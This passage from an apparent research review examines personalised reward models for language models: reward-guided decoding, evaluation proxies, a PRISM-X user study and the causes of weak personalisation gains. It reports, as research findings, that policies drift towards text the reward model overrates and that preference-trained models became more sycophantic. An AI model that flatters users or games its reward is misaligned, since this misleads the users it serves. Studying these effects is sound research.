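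Errors in the estimated rewards are also more likely to change the choice when there are many drafts. Suppose Ana's favourite has a reward of 2, the other 15 drafts have rewards of 1.4, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model ranks the favourite above any one of the other drafts 80% of the time, but above all 15 only 32% of the time, because at least one of them usually has a large error in its favour. Errors of this size often exceed half of Ana's reward gap, so the model isn't guaranteed to choose her favourite.

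Using the reward to generate new text raises a further problem, because the reward model learned from comparisons between finished responses. In reward-guided decoding, the system builds a response one token at a time. At each step, it takes the language model's most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward to each token's log-probability, and keeps the token with the highest total. The reward model therefore has to score a response from its first few words, which may reveal little about whether Ana will like the whole.

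Training a policy against the reward model avoids scoring fragments, but the policy can still drift towards text that the reward model overrates. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for new users, warns that personalisation can make this drift worse, because each user's reward function is learned from limited and possibly narrow feedback.

### From better scores to better text

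Rezk and colleagues measured how well reward-model accuracy carries over to decoding. They checked whether the score used in decoding, summed over a whole response, was higher for the response the user preferred. They then ranked the methods by this measure and by reward-model accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's τ was 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM.

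LoRe did much better than you would expect from these correlations. On the Reddit summaries, its reward model was right 82.6% of the time and its decoding score was 81%, while the language model without any reward scored 62% to 65%. The low correlation on PRISM is also less informative than it looks, because with only 139 test comparisons and most methods scoring between 56% and 66%, chance alone could change much of their order.

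Even the decoding score only ranks existing text. With Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues could compare a system's titles with the authors' own. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the two titles, out of 100.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
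| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Randomly chosen examples of the author's preferences in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward model is 19 percentage points more accurate than LoRe, yet their ROUGE-1 scores differ by only 0.01 before rounding. Rezk and colleagues conclude that ranking responses well is completely decoupled from generating good ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the rewards hardly affected the text. The two methods' scores also match almost exactly for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, which would be surprising if two such different reward models were substantially affecting the output. Rezk and colleagues chose the weight on the reward partly to keep the text fluent and the word overlap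 high, which could favour a weight too small to matter. If so, the experiment shows only that this way of using the rewards is weak, and the rewards themselves may still be useful.

VPL and the second version of LoRe had low average scores, and their results varied widely between training runs, so some runs probably failed badly. Word overlap with an author's title is only a proxy for what the author would like, since a good title can use different words.

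Word overlap is still a better test than using a reward model to score the output it guided. The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their word overlap was only half a point higher.

Other researchers ask language models to judge the responses. *P-GenRM* (2026), for instance, trains policies with a personalised reward model and has three language models rate the responses from 1 to 5. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives reason for caution, because both trained reward models and strong language-model judges correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses. The human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which lowers the correlation any judge could reach. Language models do much better when told what the user wants. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, a judge given each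 user's criteria agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the pairs.

Ma and colleagues used this judge to test whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of the final responses. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 drafts and to train a policy, then compared how the models ranked by response quality with how they ranked on the benchmark. The rank correlations were 0.26 for picking drafts and 0.37 for training, higher than for two older benchmarks. With only six models, a random order would score at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak support for their claim that the benchmark is a robust and accurate proxy.

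Selecting among complete drafts may suit personalised rewards better than guiding each token. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalised ranker chose from 64 drafts more successfully than any other method tested, on all nine datasets. Its choices scored 0.010 to 0.048 higher than those of the best general-purpose reward model on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with reference texts. On three sets of long answers, the general-purpose models did no better with 64 drafts than with one. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from personalisation, because it lacks a shared ranker trained on the same data.

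### What returning users preferred

The most direct evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, because the people whose ratings trained the models also judged the results. Each of the 530 returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM preferences, and the third also learned a code for each user. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

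| Model | Favourite first response | Change in rating against the ordinary model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM preferences, and little came from distinguishing between users. Under the logit model, participants would prefer the response from personalised training to the one from pooled training an estimated 53% of the time, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. After the full conversations, participants rated the personalised model 1.5 points higher, a small but significant difference, but they were not significantly more likely to choose it as the best model.

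Response length complicates the comparison. Both trained models wrote first responses of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 262 for the one with a description in its prompt. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose a response by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, personalised training still had a significant advantage over the ordinary model, while the effect of pooled training shrank more than that of personalised training. This is some evidence that the user codes captured more than a preference for longer answers.

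People may also choose responses that are worse for them in other ways. The trained models were more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits even after the adjustment for length. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individual users lowered the models' accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users put the four models in roughly the right order, but when GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, it reversed personalised training's narrow lead over pooled training. It picked the participant's favourite of the four 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and only 32% of the time when it held its own conversations. These simulated users can show that one training method is much better than another, but they are a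 poor test of whether a model has learned an individual's taste.

### Examples and descriptions in the prompt

Deployed systems mostly personalise without a learned reward function. According to Kirk and colleagues, the dominant approach is to put the user's instructions, or a summary of earlier conversations, into the prompt. The tests of learned user rewards discussed here come from research experiments, not deployed products.

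Results for prompting are inconsistent. In PRISM-X, prompting did worse than no personalisation. Kirk and colleagues note that they used fairly small models and unoptimised prompts, and that shorter responses explain much of the gap. On Pref-LaMP, putting examples of the author's preferences in the prompt worked better than every reward model when the language model had at least 3 billion parameters, but did not improve word overlap when it had 0.5 billion. Dong and colleagues found that an older model with 7 billion parameters performed close to chance when predicting choices from three retrieved examples.

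The form of the user information also seems to matter. Ma and colleagues found that reward models became less accurate when they received a user's raw history. When another model first turned the history into a list of criteria for the question at hand, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. Rezk and colleagues recommend using examples rather than learned rewards for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Their evidence supports this as a reasonable default for writing titles, but they did not test the quality of generated text on PRISM, where tastes vary more.

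### Which explanation fits which result?

When personalised methods fail to beat a shared model, the results suggest different causes in different cases. Users may hardly disagree, each user may supply too few comparisons, the system may use the rewards poorly, or the choices may be noisy.

Learned user rewards may help little when users rarely disagree. This explanation fits the five Reddit labellers, whose individual choices were already predicted well by the majority's choice. Barreto and colleagues also found that their method helped more as raters' preferences became more varied. The explanation is hard to check for PRISM because participants rarely judged the same responses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that user codes added little because the prompt itself may reveal a lot about the person who wrote it, so a model trained on pooled choices can adapt to different users without knowing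 who they are. To test this, researchers could answer a user's prompt once with that user's code and once with someone else's, then ask the user to choose between the responses.

*Too few comparisons* could explain why personalisation helped new users with 100 comparisons each on the Reddit summaries, but not those with an average of 14.5 on PRISM. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so varying the number of comparisons within one dataset is more informative. Dong and colleagues did this and found that more data generally helped. On P-SOUPS, however, GPO and a method that adds the user's identifier to the prompt did not improve with more data, which suggests that they could not represent the strong disagreement among that dataset's users, however much data they had.

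*Poor use of the rewards* is the best explanation for Pref-LaMP. For the largest model, relevant examples raised word overlap by 3.4 points, while the best reward-guided method raised it by 0.5, so the authors' data contained useful information. Some of it may be general information about what titles look like, and testing with examples from a different author would show how much. Decoding can't explain the small gain in PRISM-X, because Kirk and colleagues trained the policies directly.

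Noise in people's choices limits every method. Even a perfect model of Ana's rewards predicts only 78% of her pairwise picks if all three pairs are equally common. In PRISM-X, participants gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first only 69% of the time, although they made both judgements about the same conversations. Noise can also look like disagreement between users. At least two of the five Reddit labellers went against the majority on 27% of pairs, while at least three of the eight PersonalLLM users did so on 16%. Yet personalisation helped much more on PersonalLLM, where users never contradict themselves. Showing labellers some of the same pairs twice would help to separate noise from real disagreement.
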